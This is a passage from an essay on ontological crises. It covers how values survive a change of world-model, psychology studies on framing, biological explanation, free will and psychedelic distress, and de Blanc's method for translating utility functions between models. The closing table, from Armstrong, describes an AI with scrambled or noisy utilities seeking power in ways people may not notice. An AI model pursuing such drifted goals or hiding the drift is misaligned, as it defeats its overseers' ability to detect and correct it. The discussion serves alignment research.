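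Sotala answered that most ontological crises leave a person's real core values alone. Sotala suspects that these values are feelings, such as feeling loved, safe or competent. The parts of the mind that produce them must be fairly isolated from a person's other beliefs, because it would be dangerous if people could argue themselves into feeling loved while everyone was planning to kill them. Sotala guesses that these systems detect patterns in what a person sees and hears, starting with simple ones such as a caregiver's smile. A smile looks the same whether one thinks of it as a greeting or as a contraction of muscles, so learning anatomy does not interfere with detecting it.

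Sotala's example of recovery is an athlete who can no longer compete after becoming disabled. Sport may have felt fundamental to the athlete's identity, but the athlete can eventually adjust. If the underlying need was to feel competent, that need can still guide the choice of something else. Sotala makes one exception to the general claim. People who examine their own minds closely enough may come to doubt the assumptions these systems depend on, and that "can get nasty for a while".

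Loss of faith is a harder case for this view. LessWrong's entry *ontological crisis* describes a believer whose goals suddenly become obsolete or even nonsensical, and who then has to rebuild their preferences to suit the new picture of the world. If Sotala is right, the former believer still wants to feel loved and safe, but has lost something that provided those feelings. That would be a large and definite loss, closer to bereavement than to confusion. Former believers may well experience both, but someone who could say exactly what they missed would fit Sotala's account better than the entry's.

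One problem with placing the core values in feelings is that a person who wanted only to *feel* loved would have no reason to object to a convincing impostor. John Wentworth raised a related problem in the same comments: if people care about the happiness of ghosts, and their attainable utility depends only on what they will come to believe, then deceiving them about the ghosts would count as a success. Turner agreed, and gave the example of a driver heading for a cliff, whose estimate of the future stays high as long as someone keeps the driver distracted. Most people would want to know about the cliff, so their values must include facts about the world as well as feelings. A new ontology can unsettle the values that concern the world even if Sotala is right about the feelings.

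### Two kinds of doubt

Turner gives two descriptions of what goes wrong in a crisis. One is that people fail to connect their new picture of the world with the things they value. The other is that they don't know whether there is any utility to attain. A small calculation, using invented numbers that are not Turner's, shows that these two problems should affect judgements of impact differently.

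Take someone who would normally give a $20,000 bonus an impact of 10 and a burst pipe an impact of −2. The person now thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that nothing has value. If nothing has value, no outcome is better than any other, so every event has an impact of 0. The expected impacts are

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5 \times (-2) + 0.5 \times 0 = -1.$$

Both impacts have halved, but the bonus is still good, the burst pipe is still bad, and the bonus still matters five times as much. If $p$ is the probability that nothing has value, every impact shrinks to $(1-p)$ times its old size. Even when $p$ is 99 per cent, the person has the same reasons as before to accept the money and call a plumber, because the choice matters only in the remaining 1 per cent.

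Now take Tom, who is sure that something matters but not what. His employer will pay him the $20,000 only if he spends a year abroad without his partner. Tom has always valued love, and sees two equally likely translations of it into terms of brain activity. If love is a standing disposition, the distance will not harm it and the offer is worth +10. If love is the surge of feeling when the two of them are together, he will lose a year of it and the offer is worth −4. The expected impact is

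$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-4) = 3.$$

An expected impact of 3 is modestly good news, but there is an even chance that the offer is bad news for Tom. A burst pipe is worth −2 to him on either translation, so the offer is much better than a burst pipe if love is a disposition and worse if love is a surge. His decision also depends on the probability $q$ that love is a disposition. The expected impact is $10q - 4(1-q)$, which is positive only when $q$ is greater than 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

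These sums assume that the two translations measure value on comparable scales, and nothing guarantees that they do. Multiplying all of one translation's numbers by three leaves its preferences unchanged. But if Tom does this to the surge translation, the offer is worth −12 instead of −4 under that translation, and its expected impact falls from 3 to −1. He would then turn down an offer he had been ready to accept. Doubt about whether anything has value doesn't raise this difficulty, because rescaling zero still gives zero.

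Turner's phrase "massively uncertain" seems to fit Tom better. If someone suspects that nothing matters, events should feel smaller in proportion to that suspicion, which might be hard to distinguish from low mood. Events could still feel large to someone who is unsure how to translate their values, even if they don't know whether to be pleased. In the worst case, a person may be unable to think of any candidate translation, and so have no numbers to average.

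The remedy Turner describes works better for the other doubt. The idea that valuable things can have parts is a good reply to someone who thinks physics has left nothing to care about, and it might restore the bonus to 10 and the pipe to −2. It helps Tom less, because he already believes that love has parts and still has to decide whether to go.

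## What studies of people show

Turner's prediction that feelings of impact become very uncertain in an ontological crisis rests on one person's memory of one crisis. No published experiment seems to have tested it directly, but psychologists have studied closely related situations. They have reworded a choice without changing the facts, explained patients' symptoms by genes instead of life history, and given students reasons to think that neurons make their decisions. They have also interviewed people whose sense of reality broke down after taking a psychedelic drug.

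Many of these researchers report an effect size called Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals within a group differ. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

### The same deaths in different words

In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known experiment on wording, which they also describe in *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984). People imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people if nothing was done, and chose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the 152 people who read this version, 72 per cent chose the certain programme.

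Another 155 people read the options described in terms of deaths instead. Under the certain programme, 400 people would die. The gamble had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 per cent chose the certain programme, although saving 200 of 600 people is the same outcome as 400 dying.

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people measure outcomes from a reference point, and that each further life makes less difference than the one before. The first wording puts the reference point at 600 deaths, so survivors count as gains. The second puts it at no deaths, so the dead count as losses. Suppose, for illustration, that value grows with the square root of the number of lives. With the first wording, the certain programme and the gamble are worth

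$$\sqrt{200} \approx 14.1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{1}{3}\sqrt{600} \approx 8.2,$$

so the certain programme looks better. With the second wording, they are worth

$$-\sqrt{400} = -20 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\tfrac{2}{3}\sqrt{600} \approx -16.3,$$

and the gamble looks better.

The attainable-utility formula cannot produce this reversal, because its utility function assigns the same number to the outcome in which 200 people live and 400 die, however it is worded. A state-based score with a fixed baseline can't produce it either. To produce it, both accounts would need a baseline that changes with the wording and a curved scale for measuring distance from that baseline.

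The effect has mostly held up. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, gave the problem to 88,181 people in 47 countries. They found an effect of $d = 0.69$, slightly above the 0.60 from an earlier replication with 36 samples. They recruited through social media and nearly three-quarters of the respondents were women, so the figure may not hold for whole populations. The psychologist David Mandel had suggested that the effect comes from the wording, since readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200. But Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, still found the effect with more precise wording.

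The one clear failure to reproduce the effect of wording is Gaines (2025), *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, which asked 1,000 Americans to imagine setting their own state's COVID policy. Responses to the two wordings differed by only about 5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. One possible reason is that Gaines's version said the certain option would save "200 of those 600 people", which makes it easier to work out that 400 would die. The scenario's realism is a less likely reason. Most of the eleven other pandemic estimates that Gaines collected were at least as large as the pre-pandemic estimate, and in Gaines's own sample the gap was about 20 points among people who knew someone who had died of COVID. That subgroup was too small for a firm conclusion, but the result doesn't support the idea that wording stops mattering when the subject affects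 people personally.

Both versions in these experiments describe people who live or die, so nobody's ontology changes. A new description can still change how big a deal something seems while the person's ontology and values stay intact. A changed judgement is therefore not enough to show that someone's values have become undefined.

People also find the inconsistency hard to correct. Kahneman and Tversky report that people who see their two conflicting answers are typically puzzled. After rereading the problems, they still want the certain programme in one version and the gamble in the other, but they want to be consistent. One remedy would be to convert every version of a problem into one standard form before choosing. Particle physics would supply such a form, because both versions describe the same particles, but people would have no values that applied to it.

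### Patients explained by their genes

Explaining a patient's despair by neurotransmitters is closer to how the physics reader treats love. In *Effects of biological explanations for mental disorders on clinicians' empathy*, Lebowitz and Ahn (2014) asked American psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers to read about invented patients. For each disorder, one patient's condition was explained by genes and the brain, and another's by life history. The clinicians then rated from 1 to 7 how well words such as "warm", "compassionate" and "sympathetic" described their feelings towards each patient.

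They felt less empathy after the biological explanation. This was true of 132 clinicians who read about schizophrenia and social phobia, and of 105 who read about depression and obsessive–compulsive disorder. In a third study, 106 clinicians read explanations that mixed both kinds of information, and felt less empathy when biology made up most of the mixture. The published test statistics imply differences of roughly 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 standard deviations. (These compare each clinician's ratings with the same clinician's other ratings, so they are not on the same scale as the $d$ values for separate groups.)

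Lebowitz and Ahn suggest something close to the idea that people matter less to us once we see them as mechanisms. They call this mechanistic dehumanisation, but they did not test it. Their results could also mean either that biological explanations lowered clinicians' empathy or that life histories raised it. They left out a condition with no explanation because those clinicians would have known less about the patient, which would have confounded the comparison in a different way. Clinicians who read only a list of genes do not learn what happened to the patient, so they may lack a reason to feel empathy, rather than know the reason and no longer be moved by it.

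The clinicians also never rated how bad the illness was for the patient, and a doctor can feel little warmth towards someone while thinking their illness a catastrophe. They did rate treatments. When the explanation was biological, they expected psychotherapy to help less and, for every disorder except schizophrenia, medication to help more. So the biological explanation changed their forecasts as well as their feelings. On the attainable-utility account, a changed forecast is enough to change how big a deal an illness is, even for someone whose values haven't changed.

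Later reviews suggest that biological explanations shift different judgements in different directions. *Languaging psychopathology* (2024) reports that several meta-analyses link these explanations to seeing patients as dangerous, wanting to keep away from them and being pessimistic about their recovery. The evidence on blame is less settled. The same review reports that biological explanations may fail to reduce blame, whereas an earlier meta-analysis by Kvaale and colleagues, summarised in *Q: Is Addiction a Brain Disease or a Moral Failing?*, found that they do reduce it. One hypothesis is that a biological explanation makes behaviour seem less controllable, which lowers blame, but also makes the patient seem a different kind of person, which raises stigma. If so, clinicians and the public may be treating the patient's agency a little like the ghost, as something that biology has removed,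 when the facts about genes and neurons are equally compatible with treating it like the sock.

### Neurons, choices and blame

A reader of Dai's essay gave free will as an example of an ontological crisis that many people have already faced. Much everyday morality seems to assume a chooser who stands outside physics. When people meet evidence that they are physical systems, some deny it. Others treat free will as the sock and revise their idea of it until it fits the evidence, while others treat it as the ghost and conclude that it never existed.

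The British philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) that our feelings towards each other would survive even if we accepted determinism, the theory that earlier events fix everything we do. Resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings are responses to the goodwill or ill will that other people show us, and Strawson called them reactive attitudes. We can suspend them and take an "objective attitude", in which we see someone as a case to manage or treat, as a doctor may with a severely deranged patient. But Strawson thought it practically inconceivable that a theory such as determinism could make us take that attitude to everyone all the time, because we are too deeply committed to ordinary human relationships. Strawson added that if we could choose, it would be sensible to decide by what human life would gain or lose, and that the truth of determinism would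 not settle this.

Shariff, Greene and colleagues (2014), in *Free Will and Punishment*, studied one of these attitudes, the desire to make wrongdoers suffer because they deserve it. They first surveyed 244 Americans. People one standard deviation higher in belief in free will were on average about a quarter of a standard deviation higher in support for punishment as just deserts (standardised coefficient 0.24). Support for punishment that protects or benefits society did not vary with belief in free will. One would expect this pattern if losing free will made desert undefined but did not affect safety.

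Next, 46 students read one of two passages from *The Astonishing Hypothesis*, a book by the biologist Francis Crick. One passage rejected free will, and the other did not discuss it. Shariff describes the first as strongly reductive. In it, Crick concludes that "you" are nothing but a pack of neurons, which is a claim about what people consist of but sounds like a denial that they exist. The students then read about a man who had beaten someone to death. A treatment had rehabilitated him almost completely, and further imprisonment would deter nobody, so the main reason left to keep him in prison was that he deserved punishment. Students who had read the passage against free will recommended about five years, and the others about ten ($d = 0.82$).

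The researchers repeated the experiment with 88 students and a subtler approach. Some students read magazine-style articles about brain-imaging research that never mentioned free will, while others read about nuclear power and headache remedies. The neuroscience readers again gave shorter sentences ($d = 0.45$). They also blamed the killer less, but their average was still 5.48 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 6.03 in the other group. A reactive attitude that falls by half a point and stays near the top of the scale is not far from what Strawson expected. In a fourth study, students who took a neuroscience course also became less supportive of retribution. (The journal later issued a corrigendum to the paper. These are the figures in the original version.)

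The samples are small. With about 23 people in each group, an observed difference must be large, roughly $d = 0.6$, to count as statistically significant. If researchers publish only the experiments that find significant differences, the published effects will be too large.

Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences*, tried to correct for this by collecting 145 experiments up to 2019, 95 of them unpublished. Jonathan Schooler co-wrote both this paper and the one on punishment. On average, the experiments weakened belief in free will by 0.29 standard deviations, and belief in dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body, by about the same amount, so readers' picture of what a person consists of had shifted slightly. But across the nine experiments that measured punishment, it fell by only 0.15 standard deviations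 on average. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a reduction of 0.36 to an increase of 0.07, so there may be no effect. Larger experiments also tended to find smaller effects.

The related claim that disbelief in free will makes people cheat is also poorly supported. *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* (Nadelhoffer and colleagues, 2020) reports five studies, with between 162 and 982 people each, that mostly failed to reproduce the effect.

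One could read this as a victory for Strawson, but the experiments were too gentle to tell us much. Suppose the link in Shariff and colleagues' survey is causal, so that lowering belief in free will by one standard deviation lowers support for retribution by 0.24. The texts lowered belief by only 0.29, so we should expect retribution to fall by

$$0.29 \times 0.24 \approx 0.07$$

standard deviations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of $d$ at the usual level of significance, an experiment needs about $15.7/d^2$ people in each group. For $d = 0.07$ that is about 3,200, far more than any experiment on punishment in this literature seems to have had. The average result is therefore compatible with Strawson's view, and also with the view that people who completely lost their belief in free will would stop wanting revenge.

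It is also unclear whether the readers changed their minds. Belief in free will had fallen by 0.38 when researchers measured it right after the text, but by only 0.21 after another task. A person who has revised their ontology should not go back to the old one within the hour. Dai's suggestion that people only patch their everyday model would explain this pattern fairly well.

### When reality gives way

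In *Navigating groundlessness*, Argyri, Evans and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people about the existential distress they felt after a psychedelic experience. Many of them had gone through what the researchers call ontological shock, the disorientation people feel when their understanding of reality stops working. The participants had taken psilocybin, LSD, ayahuasca and other drugs, some at parties or alone and others at guided ceremonies.

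The interviewees came from a survey of 608 people who had had difficulties for more than a day after a psychedelic experience. *Extended difficulties following the use of psychedelic drugs* reports that about 17 per cent of the survey's respondents described an existential struggle, and 15 per cent confusion about what was real. In *Practitioner perspectives on extended difficulties and optimal support strategies following psychedelic experiences* (2025), existential struggle was the difficulty that practitioners reported most often.

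Some interviewees described something like the crisis Turner remembers. Eight spoke of emptiness, meaninglessness or nihilism, and one of them asked, "What's the point of showering now?" Fifteen had questioned whether things were real. But twelve described lasting fear and anxiety, and five became preoccupied with death. One man said he now feared death in a way he never had before the drug. If the only change had been a suspicion that nothing has value, death should have come to seem less important too.

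The interviews also offer a rough check on whether confusion fades during everyday activities, as Dai's proposal implies, or persists, as Turner's implies. The responses fit Dai's proposal. Twenty-two of the 26 people said they had found relief in practices that "grounded" them, such as yoga, cold showers or time with animals. One man took up the guitar and found that his worries dropped away while he played. Three people said an obsessive search for intellectual answers had been unhelpful.

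Other interviews fit less well. Eleven people said that the experience had severely disrupted their work or study. Another man kept going to his job to hold himself together, although his sense of who he was had been "obliterated into a million pieces". His everyday model might have been intact, or he might only have been acting out of habit. Fifteen people said that it had helped to educate themselves or draw on earlier experience, including philosophical, spiritual or scientific frameworks, so thinking about the problem did not always make it worse.

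The change in people's view of reality may not account for all of these difficulties. Twelve of the 26 called the experience traumatic, fifteen had flashbacks or relived it in some other way, and only two said they had had no significant personal difficulties beforehand. The researchers chose people because they had struggled, so the interviews can't show how often a changed view of reality leads to distress. Many interviewees were also looking back over several years. The researchers disclose that all eleven of them have taken psychedelics and that eight have had lasting difficulties of their own. This may have helped them understand the interviewees, but it may also have affected which themes they noticed. They did not ask whether events such as a pay rise or a burst pipe still felt important.

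### Losing God

The interviews are also relevant to Dai's doubt that loss of faith is a severe ontological crisis. Dai reasoned that God is only one item in an ontology that otherwise stays the same. Eight interviewees had moved from atheism and materialism to a spiritual view of the world, and four had given up a traditional God for something more mystical or magical. One, whom the researchers call Cal, had been thinking of becoming a rabbi. Cal unknowingly smoked cannabis laced with DMT, a powerful psychedelic, felt that no higher power came to help, and later became a pagan priestess.

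These revisions are small by Dai's measure, but they accompanied months or years of distress. The drugs and the terror may explain most of the distress, so the cases are only weak evidence against Dai's view.

A commenter on Dai's essay gave one reason why a single item could matter so much. A believer might care first about not displeasing God, and use their other preferences only to break ties. Ties are rare, because almost any two actions differ at least slightly in how likely they are to displease God. If the believer then loses their faith, those other preferences have to decide everything. The believer always had preferences about friends, money and work, but has hardly ever had to act on them and may not know what they are.

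Unlike the spare-change robot, which has no values for the states in its new model, the former believer has values for most of the states in theirs but lacks practice in using those values. This might feel much like an ontological crisis, but time and experience should help the former believer in a way they would not help the robot.

### A direct test

An experiment on Turner's prediction could borrow a good deal from the work on free will. Participants would first list a few events that might really happen to them. Some would involve love, such as a brother emigrating or a partner proposing, and others would not, such as a toothache, a burst pipe or a $20,000 bonus. They would then read one of four articles of equal length:

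- an account of the neuroscience of attachment, ending with the claim that love is nothing but chemistry
- the same account, ending with the point that things with parts, such as socks, are still real
- a description of love in cold, clinical language that contains no neuroscience
- an article about headache remedies

The article in clinical language is a control for wording effects like the one in the disease problem. If it changes people's judgements as much as the neuroscience article does, then the change comes from the wording rather than the ontology.

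Participants would rate each event from −100 to 100, and also give the lowest and highest ratings they would find reasonable. The width of that range would measure how unsure they are. Half would rate the events straight after reading, and the other half after ten minutes of planning a week's meals. Everyone would fill in a mood questionnaire, as the students in Shariff and colleagues' second experiment did. Finally, they would make a real choice, perhaps between ten dollars and a bunch of flowers for someone they love. The researchers would have to say in advance how wide a range, or how slow and inconsistent a set of choices, would count as confusion.

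The possible explanations would then predict different results for people who read that love is nothing but chemistry.

| Explanation | Events involving love | Other events | After planning meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| They no longer know how love fits into the world | Wider ranges | No change | Ranges stay wide |
| They suspect that nothing matters | Ratings closer to zero | Ratings closer to zero by the same proportion | Ratings stay closer to zero |
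| They are in a low mood | Good events rated lower | Good events rated lower | Ratings recover if mood does |
| Their everyday model is intact and they doubt only on reflection | Wider ranges | No change | Ranges return to normal |

If Turner is right about the cure, the article about socks should also lead to narrower ranges than the article that ends with "nothing but".

The experiment would need about 700 people for each article, or 2,800 in all, to detect an effect of 0.15, the average for punishment. Reliable comparisons before and after the meal planning would require more. Even then, a short article would produce mild doubt at most, and it would be wrong to try to give thousands of people a real crisis. A null result would therefore have the same weakness as the null results on free will.

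Researchers could avoid this problem by following people whose crises happen anyway. They might recruit students at the start of a course on neuroscience or the philosophy of mind, or people who contact a support group after a psychedelic experience, and ask them to rate the same events every week. Without random assignment, such a study could not prove that the new ontology caused any change. But it could compare love with toothache in the same person, during and after the crisis, without relying on anyone's memory. The strongest evidence against Turner would come from a person who sincerely says they no longer know whether love exists, but still gives their brother's departure the same ratings, with the same narrow ranges, as before.

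## Translating a utility function into a new ontology

If someone no longer knows how much a brother's departure matters, they need a way to apply their old values to their new picture of the world. De Blanc developed a translation method for a simple class of artificial agents. It finds the best match between the states of two models of the same surroundings, then uses that match to carry the old utilities over to the new model.

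### Matching two models

Both ontologies are finite-state models. Each has a fixed number of states, and the agent can't directly observe which state the model is in. At each time step the agent acts, the model enters a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on the new state. The new state and the reading can both depend partly on chance.

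Two kinds of matrix specify the model. For each action $x$, a transition matrix $T^x$ lists the probability of moving from any state to any other. An output matrix $A$ lists the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new ontologies. The agent keeps the same body, so the two models share the same actions and possible sensor readings, but they may share nothing else.

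The map $\phi$ takes each state of the new ontology to a probability distribution over states of the old one. If $U$ is the old utility function, the utility of a new state $t$ is

$$U'(t) = \sum_{s \in O_0} \phi(s \mid t)\,U(s).$$

A new state that corresponds half to an old state worth 10 and half to one worth 4 is therefore worth 7.

De Blanc wants $\phi$ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models are identical apart from the labels, $\phi$ should match each state to its counterpart, and if they are nearly identical, it should come close to doing so. De Blanc expects the models to be nearly identical in real cases, because both describe the same reality.

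To measure the quality of a match, de Blanc borrows the idea of bisimulation from computer science, where two systems are equivalent if each can simulate the other. Suppose the agent wants to know what will happen if it moves right. It can use the new model directly, or it can take a detour: translate its state into the old model, predict the result there, and translate the prediction back. With a good match, both routes give about the same answer. The way back requires a second map, $\psi$, from old states to new ones. (De Blanc writes it as $\phi^{-1}$, although it need not be a true inverse.)

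"About the same" also needs a measure, and de Blanc uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution $P$ and an approximation $Q$, it is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}.$$

The divergence is zero if $P$ and $Q$ are the same, and large if $Q$ gives little probability to things that are likely under $P$. If something is certain to happen and $Q$ gives it a probability of 0.9, the divergence is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.36 it is about 1, and at zero it is infinite. The divergence between two matrices is the sum of the divergences between their corresponding columns, where each column describes what follows from one state.

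The best pair of maps is the one that minimises

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi).$$

The first part measures how well the old model predicts movements in the new one by way of the detour, and the second how well it predicts the new model's sensor readings. The third and fourth parts do the same in the opposite direction. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra matrix in each sensor term, which makes the dimensions incompatible. This version follows de Blanc's description in words.)

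### The corridor with an extra place

De Blanc's test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and stays put if it tries to walk through an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Standing at the right end has a utility of 1, and standing anywhere else has a utility of 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places.

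De Blanc looked for the maps by hill-climbing, which means starting from random values and making small changes for as long as they improve the result. This can get stuck at a solution that no small change improves but that isn't the best overall. The best of ten runs gave this map:

| New place | Old place 1 (left end) | Old place 2 | Old place 3 | Old place 4 (right end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
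| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (middle) | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the new right end corresponds to the old one, so it gets a utility of 1 and the other four places get 0. The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc allows that one could just about argue for stopping one step short, at place 4, because the corridor is longer than the agent thought. But the sensor readings are strong evidence against this, since the agent sees neither end at place 4, whereas at the old right end it would certainly see the right end. A map that matched the two places with certainty would give the actual reading a probability of zero, and the divergence would be infinite.

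The middle row is split even if the agent knows that it is in the middle. The numbers then describe how well each of its old concepts fits that place, but the formula for $U'$ averages over them as if they were ordinary probabilities. This makes no difference to an agent that wants to be at the right end. But if its goal had been old place 3, new place 4 would be worth 1 and the middle would be worth 0.496, because the middle only about half fits the old description.

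De Blanc observes that each map nearly undoes the other, which is true at the two ends but not in the middle. If the agent translates "middle" into the old ontology and back, the result is "middle" with a probability of only 0.276, and each of the neighbouring places is more likely. Predicting through the old ontology also introduces errors. Moving right from the middle always leads to place 4, but multiplying out the published matrices shows that a prediction made this way gives place 4 a probability of only 0.36, and the right end about 0.50. So the agent should use its new model to predict the results of its actions, and the old one only to evaluate them.

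According to de Blanc, the method is also not computationally tractable for large ontologies. A household described particle by particle would be an extremely large ontology, so if people translate their values at all, they must do it some other way.

### What the extra place does to impact

De Blanc's paper does not discuss impact, but its corridor example can show what happens to impact under the attainable-utility account. The calculation below extends that example and uses an invented discount.

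Suppose that arriving at the right end is worth $0.9^k$ if it takes $k$ steps. An agent already there has an attainable utility of 1. If someone carries it to the left end, it has to walk back, which takes three steps in the old ontology and four in the new one. The losses are

$$1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.344.$$

Being carried to the left end is a setback in both ontologies, but it is about 27 per cent worse in the new one. The relative sizes of setbacks also change, because being pushed one place to the left lowers utility by 0.1 in both. Being carried to the left end is 2.7 times as bad as that in the old ontology and 3.4 times as bad in the new one.

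This change came from the distances, not from the translation map, which carried the goal across exactly. The agent used to underestimate the walk back, and it now judges the move's impact more accurately. A person who learns that something is harder to recover than they thought should likewise find its loss a bigger deal, even if their values have not changed.

The result would be different if the corridor were as long as the agent had believed and the new model only divided the walk into four steps instead of three. Each step would then take three-quarters as long. The matching discount is $0.9^{0.75} \approx 0.924$ per step, and since $0.924^4 \approx 0.729$, the loss is 0.271 again. An agent that kept the old discount of 0.9 for the shorter steps would overrate the setback just because it was counting in smaller units. De Blanc leaves open how to translate between models whose time steps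 differ in length. This matters for the move to physics, where a useful time step may be far shorter than any used in everyday planning.

### Staircases and slopes

Thomas Colthurst (2013) doubts that the composed utility function is the one the agent really wants. An agent might, for example, value each of 10 positions on a line at its number, from 0 to 9. If the agent then sees more clearly and finds 100 positions, numbered 0 to 99, the obvious map matches positions 0 to 9 with the old 0, positions 10 to 19 with the old 1, and so on.

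Under this map, the new utility function is a step function. Positions 50 to 59 are all worth 5, and position 60 is worth 6. Moving the agent permanently from 50 to 59 therefore has zero impact, but moving it one position further has an impact of 1. An agent that simply wanted to be as far along the line as possible seems unlikely to care about the move from 59 to 60 but not about any of the nine moves before it.

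Engineers call this kind of distortion aliasing, and Colthurst's remedy is "Bayesian anti-aliasing". The designer first decides how plausible each possible utility function is, by assigning it a prior probability. The agent then adopts the most plausible function that agrees with its old values on average, so that the ten positions matched with the old 5, for example, have an average utility of 5. If the prior favours smooth functions, the result should be a slope. Colthurst suggests $x/10$ as an example. (Strictly, this averages 0.45 over the first ten positions, where the old value was 0. Subtracting 0.45 everywhere fixes that without changing any preference.)

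The prior expresses what Colthurst calls meta-preferences, or preferences about what one's utility function should be like. One might prefer it to be simple, or to give similar values to two states when a single action can turn one into the other. Mathematics does not determine which meta-preferences are right, and Colthurst leaves that to the robot's designer. For example, a robot might prefer a certain amount of some resource to an even chance of twice as much. If it discovers a second resource, its old utility function does not determine whether it should be equally cautious about that one. Colthurst, as a human, is in a similar position, having evolved a fear of spiders and a brain that accepts quantum mechanics, but no adequate meta-preferences for getting from one to the other.

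A commenter replied that de Blanc's map is stochastic, so the probabilities can shift gradually from one old state to the next and the utilities need not jump. The corridor example partly supports this. If the four old places were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the five new ones would be worth 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. The utilities rise at every step, but by 1 at either end and only about 0.5 near the middle, whereas an even slope would rise by 0.75 each time. Nothing in de Blanc's method favours an even slope, because the quantity it minimises depends only on predictions, not on utilities.

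Colthurst also raises a smaller objection, that an agent rarely needs to search for a map. The evidence that leads a scientist to a new ontology usually suggests how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for instance, came with rules for combining velocities. The prankster's robot had no such help because it got its physics without any evidence. Neuroscientists who study love, however, have to begin with people who say they are in love and then look at their brains. That gives them a rough map, though perhaps one too coarse to show whether love is a surge of feeling or a standing disposition.

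### Concepts that are sure to translate

De Blanc looks for a map between two given ontologies, whereas Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start with one ontology and ask which of its concepts are certain to have a counterpart in another. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them by different latent variables, meaning quantities they infer rather than observe.

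Alice's variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation: once she knows the variable's value, she can learn nothing more about one part of the world by observing the other. The second is redundancy: she could work out the value from either part alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium very nearly meets both. She can measure it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once she knows it, she can learn almost nothing about the detailed motions in one chunk from those in a distant one.

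Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable is a natural latent, she can always compute it from Bob's variables, provided his also satisfy mediation. They also prove the converse. Bob could use a complete description of either of the two parts of the world as his latent variable. If Alice's concept is guaranteed to translate whatever he chooses, she must be able to compute it from either description, which is the redundancy condition. Both results hold approximately when the conditions hold only approximately.

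This helps the agent whose goal was to keep a region at a certain temperature, and whose new quantum ontology contained no atoms. The agent can recover temperature from the new theory without finding atoms first, as long as the theory makes the same predictions about separate chunks of gas and explains whatever they have in common.

Human values are less tidy, but the conditions may help explain why some are easier to translate than others. A friend could probably tell that Anna loves her brother from her letters last year or from her phone calls this year, so her standing disposition comes fairly close to redundancy. A surge of feeling on Tuesday may leave no trace in what she does on Wednesday. If so, the disposition is more likely than the surge to have a clear counterpart in a new ontology, though that doesn't make it the one she ought to value.

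*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a stricter kind of translation. An ontology $\lambda$ describes each possible course of events by a list of features. A linear translation from a new ontology $\hat\lambda$ is a matrix $\Psi$ that recovers the old list exactly, so that $\Psi\hat\lambda = \lambda$. If a person's utility is a weighted sum of the old features, the same matrix converts the old weights into weights for the new ones. Every course of events then keeps its old utility, and impacts change only if the person's forecasts do. The corridor has no exact translation of this kind between places, so de Blanc has to use the closest approximation.

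### When translation goes wrong

A search for the best available match will usually find something, even when no good match exists. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, discusses what he calls warrantless goals, such as an instruction to find someone's sister when that person has no sister. A matching procedure might settle on a cousin. To avoid this, the agent would need a limit on how poor a match it will accept, and de Blanc's method doesn't include one. The limit would have to separate things that turn out to have parts, like the sock, from things that turn out not to exist, like the ghost.

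Pärnpuu also argues that "ontology identification" covers several different problems. Sometimes the new model describes the same surroundings in more or less detail, as when physicists moved from atoms to subatomic particles. In other cases, the level of detail stays the same but the context changes. For example, pointing a finger is neutral in one culture and very rude in another, and describing the finger in more detail would not explain the difference.

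Even a successful theory can leave a goal with more than one interpretation. Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Levinstein on low-impact AI, gives the example of an agent that wants to maximise pleasure over time and then learns from relativity that time passes at different rates for observers who move differently. Depending on how the agent translates "time", it might accelerate happy people to nearly the speed of light, or forbid them to move at all. The interpretations agree at everyday speeds, so nobody would have had to choose between them before relativity. *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism* (Armstrong, 2021) goes on to study matches between models that are imperfect in a more technical sense.

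Armstrong also ranks what could happen to an AI whose values do not survive the move:

| Result of the crisis | Danger | Armstrong's reason |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can't make sense of the world | None | It can't do anything, though this is very unlikely |
| Its utilities are scrambled and its actions can't affect them | Low | It has no reason to do one thing rather than another |
| Its utilities are scrambled but it can affect them | Very high | It will seek power, though people may notice how bizarre its goals are |
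| It has its old utilities plus a lot of noise | Maximal | It is dangerous, and the change is hard to notice |
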